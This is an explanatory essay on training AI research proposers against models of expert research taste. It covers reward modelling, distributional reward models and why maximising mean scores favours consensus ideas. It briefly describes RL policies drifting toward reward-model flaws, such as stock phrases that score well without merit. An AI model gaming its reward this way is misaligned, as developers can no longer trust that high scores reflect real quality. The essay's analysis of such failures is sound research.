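# Why maximizing average expert scores steers automated research toward consensus, even when disagreement is modelled

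## How a model of research taste becomes a training signal

Research taste is the ability to tell which research ideas are worth pursuing before anyone has carried them out. Scientists use it when they choose a project, referee a grant proposal or talk a student out of a topic. Language models can now write research proposals in bulk, and several groups have tried to give them taste as well. Developers usually start by collecting records of which ideas scientists valued and fitting a model that predicts those judgments. They then train another model to propose ideas that the first model scores highly. The training signal is called a research-taste reward, which is a score for an idea based on a prediction of how experts or the research community would value it.

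Experts often disagree about an untested idea, but the plan assumes they share a single verdict that can be predicted. Some ideas that most experts would dismiss have a few serious supporters. How those ideas fare depends on how the scoring combines opinions and on the objective given to the proposing model.

### The policy, the reward model and the penalty

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model being trained. A language model assigns a probability to every text it could write, so a policy that proposes research is a probability distribution over ideas. The usual notation is $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ answers the prompt $x$ with the idea $y$. Training changes $\theta$, which changes how often the model proposes each idea.

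In mathematics or programming a checker can score each answer. No checker exists for the worth of an untested idea, so developers fit a reward model, which takes an idea and returns a number. They usually fit it to comparisons. For many pairs of ideas they have a record of which one people preferred, and they adjust the scores $r$ until this formula matches the record as closely as possible:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

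This is called the Bradley–Terry model. Equal scores predict an even contest, and a lead of 2 points predicts a win 88% of the time. If raters split 70 to 30 over a pair, the gap between the two scores comes out at about 0.85, whether every rater was mildly unsure or three in ten firmly held the opposite view.

Reinforcement learning then runs in a loop. The policy writes several ideas for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring ideas more probable and the lower-scoring ones less so. Over many prompts this pushes up the average score of whatever the policy produces:

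$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x, y) \,\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over ideas drawn from the policy.

Left to run freely, the loop tends to drift toward flaws in the reward model, such as stock phrases that score well for no good reason. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

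$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(x, y) \,\right] - \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, normally the policy before this round of training. If the policy now proposes an idea ten times as often as the reference model did, the logarithm is about 2.3, and $\beta$ sets how much that lowers the reward. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference model.

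### Where the labels come from

Citations are the easiest labels to collect. Databases hold them for millions of papers, and each count combines the decisions of many researchers. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object that citations are a poor substitute for judgment when a decision is made. Citations build up over years and depend on the venue's prestige and the authors' networks, and reviewers can't see them when weighing an idea.

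Their own labels are publication decisions. They sorted journals in eight social sciences into four tiers of prestige and reduced each article to a short pitch with its research question and theoretical framing, leaving out the methods, results, and author and journal names. They then fine-tuned fairly small language models to predict the tier from the pitch alone. The best model's accuracy in each field ranged from 55.0% (public administration) to 85.5% (psychology), compared with 25% for guessing.

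In management, Gong and colleagues also gave the task to 48 journal editors and editorial board members. The editors were right 36.2% of the time on average. Their majority vote was right 41.6% of the time, counting only the 89 of 120 pitches where the vote produced a clear winner. The best fine-tuned model was right 59.2% of the time. This doesn't establish that the model has better taste than the editors, since the target is where an article appeared and the model had trained on thousands of such examples. The editors' disagreement with each other is more informative. Their Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.047. A measure that gives credit for near misses was 0.307, so the editors shared a rough sense of better and worse but placed the cutoffs between categories differently. The fine-tuned models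 agreed with one another far more, with pairwise kappas of 0.50 to 0.60, so training on where articles were published had replaced scattered opinions with a much more uniform one.

Direct expert ratings are closer to what a taste model is meant to predict, but they cost much more to collect. The largest set so far comes from Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. For 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, they asked the scientists who wrote them to rate ideas that language models had generated from the scientists' own papers. In response, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings, covering novelty, feasibility, the probability that the idea is true, and willingness to adopt it. Bao and colleagues used the first three to compare ideas rated by the same scientist, then fitted a reward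 model to these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula, plus a term for the size of the gap between ratings.

On comparisons held back from training, the biology version of that reward model picked the same winner as the scientist 69% of the time for novelty, 67% for probability and 62% for feasibility. Using 26,731 conference submissions with public reviews, Bao and colleagues found that two human reviewers' scores put a pair of submissions in the same order only 61.0% of the time. The material is different, so the comparison is loose, but a taste model that agrees with experts about two-thirds of the time may already be near the limit set by how often experts agree with each other.

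In their ratings, scientists were also more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own work, and an idea's probability of being true counted more than twice as much toward that willingness as its novelty did. A reward based on willingness to adopt would train both preferences into the policy.

The labels can also come from a single researcher's judgments, which avoids conflict between raters but yields a small data set.

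### Scientific Judge and Scientific Thinker

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) carried out every step from producing labels to training a proposer. They started with 2.1 million papers published through 2024 on the preprint server arXiv, and paired papers from the same subfield and roughly the same date. They kept a pair only if the citation gap was at least 8 and at least 30% of the more-cited paper's count. This left 720,341 pairs, about 83% of them from physics.

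Their reward model, Scientific Judge, reads two titles and abstracts, writes out its reasoning and predicts which paper has more citations. They trained it by reinforcement learning too, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They tested it on 1,000 new pairs with wider citation gaps, and counted an answer as correct only if it was right with the papers in either order. The 30-billion-parameter version scored 82.7%, up from 69.7% before training. That is only slightly better than GPT-5.4 Thinking, a strong general model from OpenAI, which scored 81.6% without this training. Accuracy held up on papers from 2025, at 83.1%.

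Tong and colleagues also tested whether a judge of citations can predict peer review, using submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR. The Judge reached 88.5%. But for each year, they had dropped the half of the papers on which reviewers' ratings varied most, then kept only the top and bottom tenth of the rest by average rating. The 88.5% therefore describes papers that reviewers broadly agreed about, with a wide gap between the high-rated and low-rated ones. How the Judge would rank a paper that split its reviewers remains an open question.

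The Judge's written reasoning gives some idea of what it learned. In one pair, it favoured a report on Kimi k1.5, a large language model, over work on formally verified learning because the second topic was specialized and would interest fewer people. The Kimi report did receive more citations. The paper praises the Judge for tracking broad relevance "rather than overvaluing technical rigor in a niche subfield".

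The policy is Scientific Thinker. It reads the title and abstract of a recent, highly cited paper and proposes a follow-up idea. Tong and colleagues trained it on 4,000 such papers. For each one the policy wrote eight ideas, and the Judge compared every idea with every other, which makes 28 contests. An idea's reward is its win rate, the share of its seven contests that it wins:

$$r(y) = \frac{\text{number of rival ideas that } y \text{ beats}}{G - 1}$$

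$G$ is the group size, here eight. Every contest has one winner, so the average reward in a group is always one half, however good or bad the ideas are. The signal is therefore purely relative, an estimate of how often an idea would beat another idea from the same policy. Training makes the frequent winners more common. The Judge in this stage was the smaller version with 4 billion parameters, which had scored 77.3%. The KL penalty was light, with $\beta$ set to 0.001, compared with 0.03 in the Judge's own training.

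After training, the 30-billion-parameter Thinker's ideas beat those of the same model before training in 81.5% of contests on 200 seed papers from the training period, and in 83.0% on 200 later ones. Three other language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro), not scientists, judged the contests by majority vote, using the same criterion as the Thinker's training, which was which of two papers has the higher citation count. On real papers, the panel picked the more cited one 84.4% of the time. This is decent evidence that it can predict citations, but weaker evidence about the ideas, because nobody carried them out.

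As a control, Tong and colleagues trained another copy of the Thinker with a reward model that had not been trained on the citation data. That copy still beat the base model 73.0% of the time, compared with 81.5% with the citation-trained reward model. Most of the improvement therefore came from optimizing toward what language models already tend to pick, and the 720,000 citation pairs added 8.5 points.

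In one of the worked cases, the seed paper argued that a common form of reinforcement learning narrows the range of solutions a model explores. The untrained model's idea was to reshape the output distribution before reinforcement learning begins, while the trained Thinker's was to add an exploration bonus to the reward. All three judges chose the Thinker's idea, and two of them gave ease of adoption as a reason. This is only one case, but one would expect a citation reward to favour ideas that are easy to adopt.

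The paper's formal definition points the same way. It defines the impact of a paper $p$ as its expected citations added up over all future years, and a model's ability to generate ideas as the average impact of its proposals across seed papers $s$:

$$I(p) = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}[c_t(p)], \qquad \text{ThinkerCap}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\, I(\text{Thinker}_\phi(s)) \,\right]$$

Here $c_t(p)$ is the number of new citations in year $t$, and $\phi$ stands for the proposing model. The formula averages over how a paper's citations might turn out and over seed papers. Neither average depends on how much the ideas differ, so a model that proposed variations on one popular theme for every seed paper could score as high as a model whose ideas covered a whole field.

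Unlike this definition, the training signal can favor a safe idea over a risky one with a higher expected citation count. Suppose a risky idea has a one-in-ten chance of 1,000 citations and otherwise gets 5, while a safer idea reliably gets 50. The risky idea has the higher expected count, about 105, so the definition ranks it first. But the safer idea wins nine comparisons in ten, so a judge rewarded for predicting the winner should pick it, unless the abstract reveals whether the risky idea will succeed.

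We don't know whether training narrowed the Thinker's range of ideas. The appendices on the Thinker include its prompts, settings, evaluation protocol and three worked cases, but no measure of how varied its ideas were before and after training. Tong and colleagues list better recognition of distinctive and diverse ideas as future work.

### How far experts agree about a proposal

A citation count is a sum, so it hides any disagreement behind it. The most useful source on the disagreement itself is a benchmark of proposals in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. They had Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Four researchers scored each set of three from 1 to 5 and stated how confident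 they were. They then met in pairs, discussed their differences and revised their scores.

Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two colleagues in the other pair, with whom the researcher had not discussed the proposals. Before any discussion, agreement was 53%, where a coin toss would give 50%. After discussion, agreement across all the revised scores was no better, at 49%. It rose to 68% only among revised judgments that the researcher held with strong confidence. Few judgments met that condition, so the 68% figure comes from 58 comparisons, compared with 328 (excluding ties) for the 53% figure.

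For the benchmark, they also required a gap of at least 2 points between the two proposals and limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, on which colleagues' scores agreed with the label 77% of the time. On 16 of these pairs, most of the colleagues' scores still went against the label. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so a high score on TASTE would partly mean predicting that person's labels well.

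None of the 19 models tested could reliably predict a particular researcher's scores. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 60% accuracy, and the weakest reached 41%. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. The models were instructed to predict the researcher's score and set aside their own preferences. When they also received examples of that researcher's past scores, they often used crude rules, such as which techniques the person seemed to like.

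The preferences in these labels also differ from those that Bao and colleagues found. The safety researchers tended to prefer the proposal that models rated as more novel and to mark down the one that models rated as easier to carry out, while the scientists in the larger survey tended to favor what was probable. A reward model fitted to one group would steer a policy differently from one fitted to the other, though either could fairly be called a model of expert taste.

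Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used a language model to sort 129 disagreements by main cause. In 17% a researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. More careful reading would resolve much of this disagreement. In another 23% the researchers held different expectations about the world, for example about how well a technique would generalize, and in 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. Collecting more ratings would not remove such disagreements, because the researchers understood the proposal and still valued it differently.

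A filter for confidence and agreement discards both misreadings and proposals that one informed researcher would back and three would turn down. A distributional reward model, which predicts the whole spread of scores for an idea instead of a single number, would at least keep a record of the lone supporter. But does modelling the disagreement protect minority views once a policy is trained against the model?

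## What a distributional reward model records

How well a distributional reward model can protect a minority view depends first on what it stores about each idea. The approach goes back to *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), which studied chatbots. Chatbot developers pool comparisons from many people and fit a single reward model to the pool.

### Hidden context

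The paper starts from hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's judgment but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. In its example, a company trains a chatbot to advise high school students on college admissions. The company asks users whether they want to read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather read something else. The reward model receives the conversation but not the user's income, so it gives low scores to answers about the grants. The chatbot then mentions them less, which barely affects most users but badly hurts the poorer ones.

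Siththaranjan and colleagues write the value of an alternative as $u(a, z)$, where $a$ is the alternative and $z$ is the hidden context. The share of comparisons that $a$ wins against $b$ is then an average over $z$, with a tie counting as half a win:

$$p(a, b) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\, \mathbf{1}\{u(a,z) > u(b,z)\} \,\right]$$

Hidden context can be a fact that the rater had and the model lacks, the objective the rater was applying, the rater's identity, or random error in the judgment. For research ideas, the rater's identity matters most. If $z$ is the rater, $u(a,z)$ is a table of scores with a row for each idea $a$ and a column for each rater. An ordinary reward model reduces each row to one number. When it learns from comparisons, it ranks the rows by a voting rule called the Borda count. A distributional model keeps more of the information in each row.

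### Five ideas and ten raters

Suppose ten qualified raters score five research ideas from 0 to 10. B is a close variant of A.

| Idea | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 from all ten raters | 7.0 | 0 |
| B | 6.5 from all ten raters | 6.5 | 0 |
| C | 10 from raters 1–3, 4 from the rest | 5.8 | 2.75 |
| D | 9 from raters 4–6, 4 from the rest | 5.5 | 2.29 |
| E | 10 from rater 10, 1 from the rest | 1.9 | 2.70 |

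A and B are consensus ideas. C, D and E are contested, since most raters score them low but a minority scores each very high. C and E have almost the same standard deviation. However, three in ten raters think C is as good as an idea can be and the rest find it mediocre, while nine in ten think E is close to worthless. A large spread alone doesn't show that an idea is promising, and a reward that just added a bonus for disagreement would treat C and E nearly alike.

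### Two ways to store a distribution

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose two forms of distributional model. The mean-and-variance model outputs two numbers for each alternative, $\hat\mu(a)$ and $\hat\sigma(a)$, and treats the scores as a bell curve with that centre and width. Let $g = \hat\mu(a) - \hat\mu(b)$ be the gap between two centres and $v = \hat\sigma(a)^2 + \hat\sigma(b)^2$ the sum of the two variances. The model's probability that a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ is then

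$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \Phi\left( g / \sqrt{v} \right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the standardized gap into a probability. The loss for a comparison that $a$ won is the negative logarithm of this probability. If one idea leads another by one point, it should win 92% of comparisons when both have a standard deviation of 0.5, but only 64% when both have a standard deviation of 2. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can account for the lower win rate only by moving the two scores closer together.

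A bell curve fits contested ideas poorly. For idea C, a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation as the scores peaks at 5.8, which no rater gave, and puts only 6% of its weight at 10 or above, although 30% of the raters gave a 10. The fit is worse for E, whose scores have a mean of 1.9 and a standard deviation of 2.7. A 10 is three standard deviations above that mean, so the curve implies that about one rater in 740 would score E that high, when one in ten did. A model that uses a bell curve can therefore match E's mean and variance exactly and still give almost no probability to the score from its only supporter.

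The categorical model avoids this. It fixes a list of possible scores $u_1 < \dots < u_n$ and gives each a probability, so with the eleven whole numbers from 0 to 10 it could store idea E as 90% at 1 and 10% at 10. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a score drawn for $a$ beats a score drawn for $b$:

$$-\log \sum_{i,j} \hat p(u_i \mid a)\, \hat p(u_j \mid b)\, w_{ij}$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ is 1 if $u_i > u_j$, 0 if $u_i < u_j$ and one half for a tie.

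Both forms give a measure of how much hidden context there is in a dataset. It copies the $r^2$ of ordinary regression:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{Var}[\hat\mu(a)]}{\text{Var}[\hat\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma(a)^2]}$$

The visible text can explain only the variation between alternatives, which is the numerator. The denominator also includes the average variation within an alternative. For the five ideas above, $r^2$ is about 0.45, so more than half of the variation in scores comes from differences between raters.

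Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the measure on a public dataset from Anthropic. In half of its comparisons, raters had picked the more helpful of two chatbot responses, and in the other half the more harmless one. The mean-and-variance model gave an $r^2$ of 0.89 on the helpfulness half, 0.77 on the harmlessness half and 0.53 on the two combined. A working measure should drop like this, because only the combined data hides which objective the rater was using. The categorical model's $r^2$ also fell, from 0.63 on helpfulness and 0.53 on harmlessness to 0.41 on the combined data. But the two models give quite different values on the same data, so a single $r^2$ means little without another from the same kind of model to compare it with. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the spread mainly for caution, by scoring each response with a value near the bottom of its distribution.

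### Estimating the spread from real ratings

Comparisons alone don't determine the zero point or scale of the distributions. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the predicted win rates stay the same if you add a constant to every mean, or multiply every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number. Neither change affects $r^2$, because it is a ratio of variances. But the multiplication does change differences measured in points, so comparisons alone can't support a statement such as "raters differ by about 3 points on this idea".

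Their remedy is to ask two more yes-or-no questions about individual items: does this one clear a low bar $\tau_1$, and does it clear a high bar $\tau_2$? If a share $q_1$ of raters answers yes to the first question and $q_2$ to the second, then with $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$,

$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1$$

If 80% of raters put a proposal above 4 and 30% put it above 8, the formulas give a mean of about 6.5 and a standard deviation of about 2.9. Fang and colleagues had no such answers from people, so they generated them with other reward models and language-model judges. Developers who collect direct scores, as in TASTE, don't need to do this. In both cases, the formulas assume that the scores follow a bell curve.

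Wang, He and colleagues drop that assumption in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026). Their model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a score, conditioned on the text, much as image generators refine noise into a picture. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores, whose distribution can take any shape, including two separate clusters. This flexibility seems necessary. In a chatbot dataset where several people rated each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4, 28% of responses had ratings in separate clusters, and 24% had both low and high ratings.

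The model picks up some of this structure. Its scores fell into separate clusters for 63% of the responses that had both low and high human ratings, but also for 38% of the responses whose human ratings were within a point of each other. Two clusters in its output are therefore weak evidence that raters split into two camps. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports a similar limit for models that predict whole rating distributions. Across three datasets, predicted and actual variance had rank correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.45.

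Part of the difficulty is that preference datasets typically have only about three raters per item, as *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) notes. If three of the ten raters above, chosen at random, scored each idea, the sample would miss all of C's supporters 29% of the time and E's one supporter 70% of the time. A reward model can partly make up for this by learning from similar ideas, but an unusual idea has few similar ones. *Artificial Hivemind* also found that reward-model scores tracked human ratings less well on responses where people disagreed.

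### Where the spread comes from

Even an accurate estimate of the spread combines differences that call for different responses. Some of the spread comes from careless or noisy rating. A tired reviewer may overlook a proposal's control group and mark it down for lacking one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotation responses often reflect no real preference, and suggests checking whether the same person answers consistently. This kind of spread should shrink when reviewers reread carefully, and there is no reason to preserve it.

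Rater error probably doesn't explain most of the spread, at least for chatbots. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, went through disagreements in two datasets by hand and found that over 75% involved matters on which reasonable people differ, such as verbosity, complexity or how to read an ambiguous request. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), which trains automatic raters to predict the full distribution of human judgments, cites earlier findings that disagreement on subjective tasks is reproducible, which careless errors wouldn't be. Misreading may matter more for research proposals, which take longer to understand than chatbot responses, and it accounted for a noticeable share of the disagreements in TASTE.

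Raters can also apply different standards of value. Two physicists may both expect a proposed experiment to succeed and to add one more digit to a known constant. One considers that worth three years and the other doesn't, and the result of the experiment won't settle it. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, build a model of exactly this. They score each proposal once on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth, and these scores are the same for everyone. Each researcher $u$ then gets a personal set of weights $w_u$, and prefers proposal $A$ to $B$ when

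$$w_u \cdot \left(\hat s(A) - \hat s(B)\right) + \text{(adjustments from conditional rules)} > 0$$

where $\hat s$ is the list of criterion scores. From 15 comparisons each by seven researchers in quantum algorithms, they found sharply different tastes, including opposite choices on the same pair of proposals when one was better on some criteria and worse on others.

Because everyone shares the criterion scores, though, the model can only represent disagreement about the proposal itself as a difference in taste. That disagreement is often about whether the idea will work. Two immunologists may agree that a universal flu vaccine would be very valuable but disagree about whether a proposed antigen will give lasting protection. A trial can resolve this kind of disagreement, so a contested idea may be worth testing just to find out who is right.

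In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) found signs of such differences among experts who scored about 300 product ideas. The experts' average scores varied most on user need and market size. Hirota and colleagues note that these scores depend on unstated assumptions about who would buy the product. A single overall rating can't separate these assumptions from standards of value, but a form that asks about each might. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had language models score the feasibility and expected effectiveness of research ideas separately from their significance, but the two human raters gave only an overall score.

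Unlike disagreement among experts, model uncertainty concerns the reward model and would exist even if every expert agreed. A reward model fitted to machine-learning proposals may give a wide range of scores to a glaciology proposal simply because its training data contained nothing similar. More glaciology ratings would narrow that range, but if glaciologists really were split, more ratings would only measure the split more precisely. Siththaranjan and colleagues state explicitly that their distributions are meant to capture hidden context, not the uncertainty that comes from limited data.

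Later work often uses one spread to represent both rater disagreement and the model's own uncertainty. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats the width of its score distributions as a measure of both the model's confidence and disagreement between annotators. Wang and colleagues likewise compare their distributions with human disagreement, then use them to decide which of the model's verdicts to discard as unreliable. In a research-taste reward, this confusion could lead a developer who wants to protect contested ideas to protect whatever is unfamiliar to the reward model, including nonsense. A common way to separate disagreement from uncertainty is to fit several reward models to the same ratings. If the models predict different distributions, the data is too sparse, but if they all predict the same wide distribution, the raters probably do disagree.

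### Which raters support which ideas

Each distribution so far is marginal, meaning it describes the scores of only one idea. The distributions show that three in ten raters gave C a 10 and three in ten gave D a 9, but not whether these were the same raters.

In the table above, C and D have different strong supporters, so pursuing both gives six raters at least one project they strongly support. If raters 1 to 3 had instead been the ones who gave D a 9, the pair would have only three strong supporters, and the other seven raters would think both projects mediocre. This difference matters a lot if the agenda is meant to cover several schools of thought, but marginal distributions don't capture it, because each idea's scores are distributed the same way in both cases.

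Comparisons between C and D contain some evidence about this. If ties count as half a win, C wins 50% of them when the supporters are different people and 65% when they are the same. But the categorical loss multiplies the two ideas' probabilities, as if one person had scored C and an unrelated person had scored D, so even with the correct distribution for each idea, the model predicts that C wins 54.5% in both cases.

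Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, call the missing information "persistent annotator identity". They accept that it doesn't matter for judging a single chatbot response. It does matter in tasks with several steps, such as a research agenda, because the marginal distributions look the same whether the steps serve one group throughout or each group in turn.

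The direct solution is to record who gave each rating and fit a model to each person. Gu and colleagues did this for two PhD researchers, who each rated 2,000 ideas. On new pairs of ideas, the model fitted to the first researcher's ratings matched that researcher's ordering 77% of the time, and the model fitted to the second researcher's ratings matched it 75% of the time. On the second researcher's pairs, the second researcher's model matched 80% of the time and the first researcher's model 75%. So most of what the models learned was common to both people, though with only two it's hard to say how typical this is. Models fitted to language models' ratings matched the two researchers' orderings much less often, 46% to 67% of the time.

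Most experts would not agree to give two thousand ratings. Hirota and colleagues showed a language model up to nine of an evaluator's past scores, and on most criteria it matched that evaluator better than when the examples came from other people. In TASTE, however, models often drew crude rules from past scores, which suggests that a handful of ratings may not be enough for research proposals. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, reduce the burden by extracting a few shared directions of preference from anonymous feedback and then fitting each new user with a limited number of queries. So far they have tested this on simulated control tasks.

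Nobody can fully recover each rater's preferences from comparisons that don't record who made them. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, cite proofs that infinitely many mixtures of raters produce the same win rates. They therefore settle for a set of reward functions that each score every item, chosen so that the share scoring $a$ above $b$ matches the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$. Each function behaves like one coherent rater, although it may not correspond to any real person.

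They also prove that one can remove the functions that disagree most with the population and still match the win rates closely. They intend this to protect against extreme views, but it would also make E's only supporter easy to lose. If there are ten equally weighted functions, one for each rater, removing rater 10's function changes the predicted share for any pair by at most 0.1, a squared error of at most 0.01. A model can therefore match the win rates well even if it no longer includes a lone expert.

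A developer who keeps every rater's scores still has to combine them into a single reward for each idea before reinforcement learning begins. Wang and colleagues used the mean when they trained a chatbot with their diffusion model.

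## Why maximizing the expected score discards disagreement

The mean looks like a fair way to combine scores, since it counts every rater equally. But once the mean is the reward, nothing else that a distributional reward model has learned about an idea affects what the policy learns to propose. The argument has four steps:

1. The expected-score objective averages over raters and over the ideas that the policy proposes.
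2. Averages are linear, so replacing each idea's distribution of scores with its mean doesn't change which policy is best.
3. On a scale with a fixed top, contested ideas rarely have the highest mean.
4. Training concentrates the policy on the ideas with the highest means.

If all four claims hold, the policy will mostly propose consensus ideas, however well the reward model predicts disagreement. The claims about averaging are mathematical facts, but those about contested ideas and concentration can fail because they depend on the rating scale, the rival ideas and the training settings.

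### Why the spread drops out

Let $u(y,z)$ be the score that rater $z$ gives idea $y$, $P(z)$ the weight on that rater, and $\mu(y)$ the mean score of $y$. The expected score of a policy $\pi$ is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y) \sum_z P(z)\, u(y,z) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, \mu(y)$$

The inner sum is the mean score of idea $y$, so the raters' opinions affect the objective only through $\mu$. If two reward models match on the mean score of each idea, then each policy has the same expected score under both, and the same policy is best under both. A KL penalty doesn't change this, because it depends only on how often the policy and the reference model propose each idea. A distributional reward model might estimate the means more accurately than an ordinary one, but that is the only advantage it can have under this objective.

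The proof also applies when a developer scores each proposal with the predicted opinion of one randomly chosen rater. Idea C from the five-idea example then gets 10 on some draws and 4 on others, but it still averages 5.8 over many draws, and the randomness only makes the updates noisier. Modelling each rater separately and then averaging their scores also gives C a score of 5.8.

Some training methods do respond to the spread, because their update rule isn't linear even though the objective is. Tong and colleagues used GRPO, which subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In a group with seven copies of A and one C, where a randomly drawn rater scores C, a 10 for C and a 4 for C give rewards of the same size with opposite signs. Seven raters in ten would give the 4, so on average training pushes C down. This would happen even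 if C's supporters could score it at 100, because the division cancels the size of C's lead over A. In this case the nonlinear update makes things worse for the contested idea.

### When a contested idea has the highest mean

Suppose a share $q$ of raters gives an idea a high score $h$ and everyone else gives it a low score $l$. Its mean is $l + q(h - l)$, which beats a consensus idea with mean $m$ when

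$$q > \frac{m - l}{h - l}$$

For C to pass A, which has a mean of 7, the share of raters who support C must exceed $(7-4)/(10-4)$, or one half. If the other raters gave C a 6 instead of a 4, more than a quarter would be enough, and C's three supporters in ten would bring its mean to 7.2. If the best consensus idea scored only 5, C could win with the support of more than one rater in six, even with 4s from everyone else. So a contested idea can have the highest mean when its critics are lukewarm or when the consensus alternatives are poor. C would lead if A and B were removed from the list, and a field that has used up its obvious ideas might be in a similar situation.

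Stronger competition makes it much harder for a divisive idea to win. If more than half of the raters give an idea 4 or less, its mean must be below 7, because the maximum score is 10. The possible spread also narrows as the mean approaches 10. Every score $s$ between 0 and 10 satisfies $s^2 \le 10s$, and averaging both sides shows that the variance can't exceed $\mu(10 - \mu)$. The standard deviation can therefore be at most 5 when the mean is 5, 3 when it is 9, and 1 when it is 9.9. A policy that searches thousands of ideas for very high means will find ideas on which raters barely disagree.

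The cap on the scale is partly responsible for C's lower mean. C's supporters gave it a 10 because they couldn't go higher. If they could score it above 14, C would have a higher mean than A with no change in anyone else's opinion. Averaging can also favour a minority. In the college-admissions example of Siththaranjan and colleagues, averaging the actual benefits would favour telling students about Pell Grants, because the poorer students gain so much.

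Without the cap, E's only supporter could put it ahead of A by scoring it above 61, although the other nine raters think it almost worthless. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and a cap limits how far one enthusiast can outweigh everyone else. But raters can still game the average with a cap in place. If C's three supporters gave A and B zeros, A's mean would fall to 4.9 and B's to 4.55, and C would lead.

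### Scores measure approval, not value

A good defence of the mean is that the usual advice for choosing under uncertainty is to maximize expected value. An average of value already counts a long shot's small chance of a large payoff, and in the earlier citation example the risky idea had the higher average. On this view, a contested idea with a lower average is the worse bet.

Maximizing the expected score works if the scores measure value. But expert ratings measure something closer to approval, on a scale that compresses large differences. Two raters may both give an idea a 10 when one thinks it would open a new field and the other thinks it would make an excellent paper.

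How much the compression matters depends on how much value each point represents. Suppose each extra point doubles an idea's value, so a score of $s$ is worth $2^s$. A is then worth 128 and B about 91. C averages 318, because three raters' scores convert to 1,024 each and the other seven convert to 16 each. D averages 165, and E, at 104, also passes B. If each point adds only 20% to the value, A stays ahead of C. C overtakes A when each point adds about 33%. Raters who fill in a form from 0 to 10 never state this conversion, so we can't tell from the mean score which idea has the higher expected value.

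The calculation also treats each rater as equally likely to be right. If the seven critics of C are correct, C is worth 16 no matter what its supporters think. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticises majority-favouring training but concedes that it can help when disagreement comes from random error, because it then removes noise as a majority vote would. In the chatbot data used in the paper, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and the paper cites work attributing much of that to noise. So the compression of scores is a reason to distrust the mean, but whether minority supporters deserve more weight depends on how often they turn out to be right.

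### What a model learns from comparisons

So far the reward has been the true mean. A model fitted to direct scores by least squares does learn the mean, given enough data, but most reward models learn from comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the Bradley–Terry method then ranks ideas by their Borda count, which is an idea's average win rate against the others:

$$\hat r(a) > \hat r(b) \iff \text{BC}(a) > \text{BC}(b)$$

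They assume unlimited comparisons between pairs chosen at random and a model that can give each idea any score. The reason is easy to see from the loss function. Leaving aside a small penalty on large scores, the loss is lowest when each idea's predicted wins match its actual wins:

$$\sum_{b} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat r(a) - \hat r(b))}} = \sum_{b} p(a, b)$$

Both sums run over all the ideas and count an idea's comparison with itself as half a win. The left side is the same increasing function of $\hat r(a)$ for every idea, so an idea with more wins gets a higher score.

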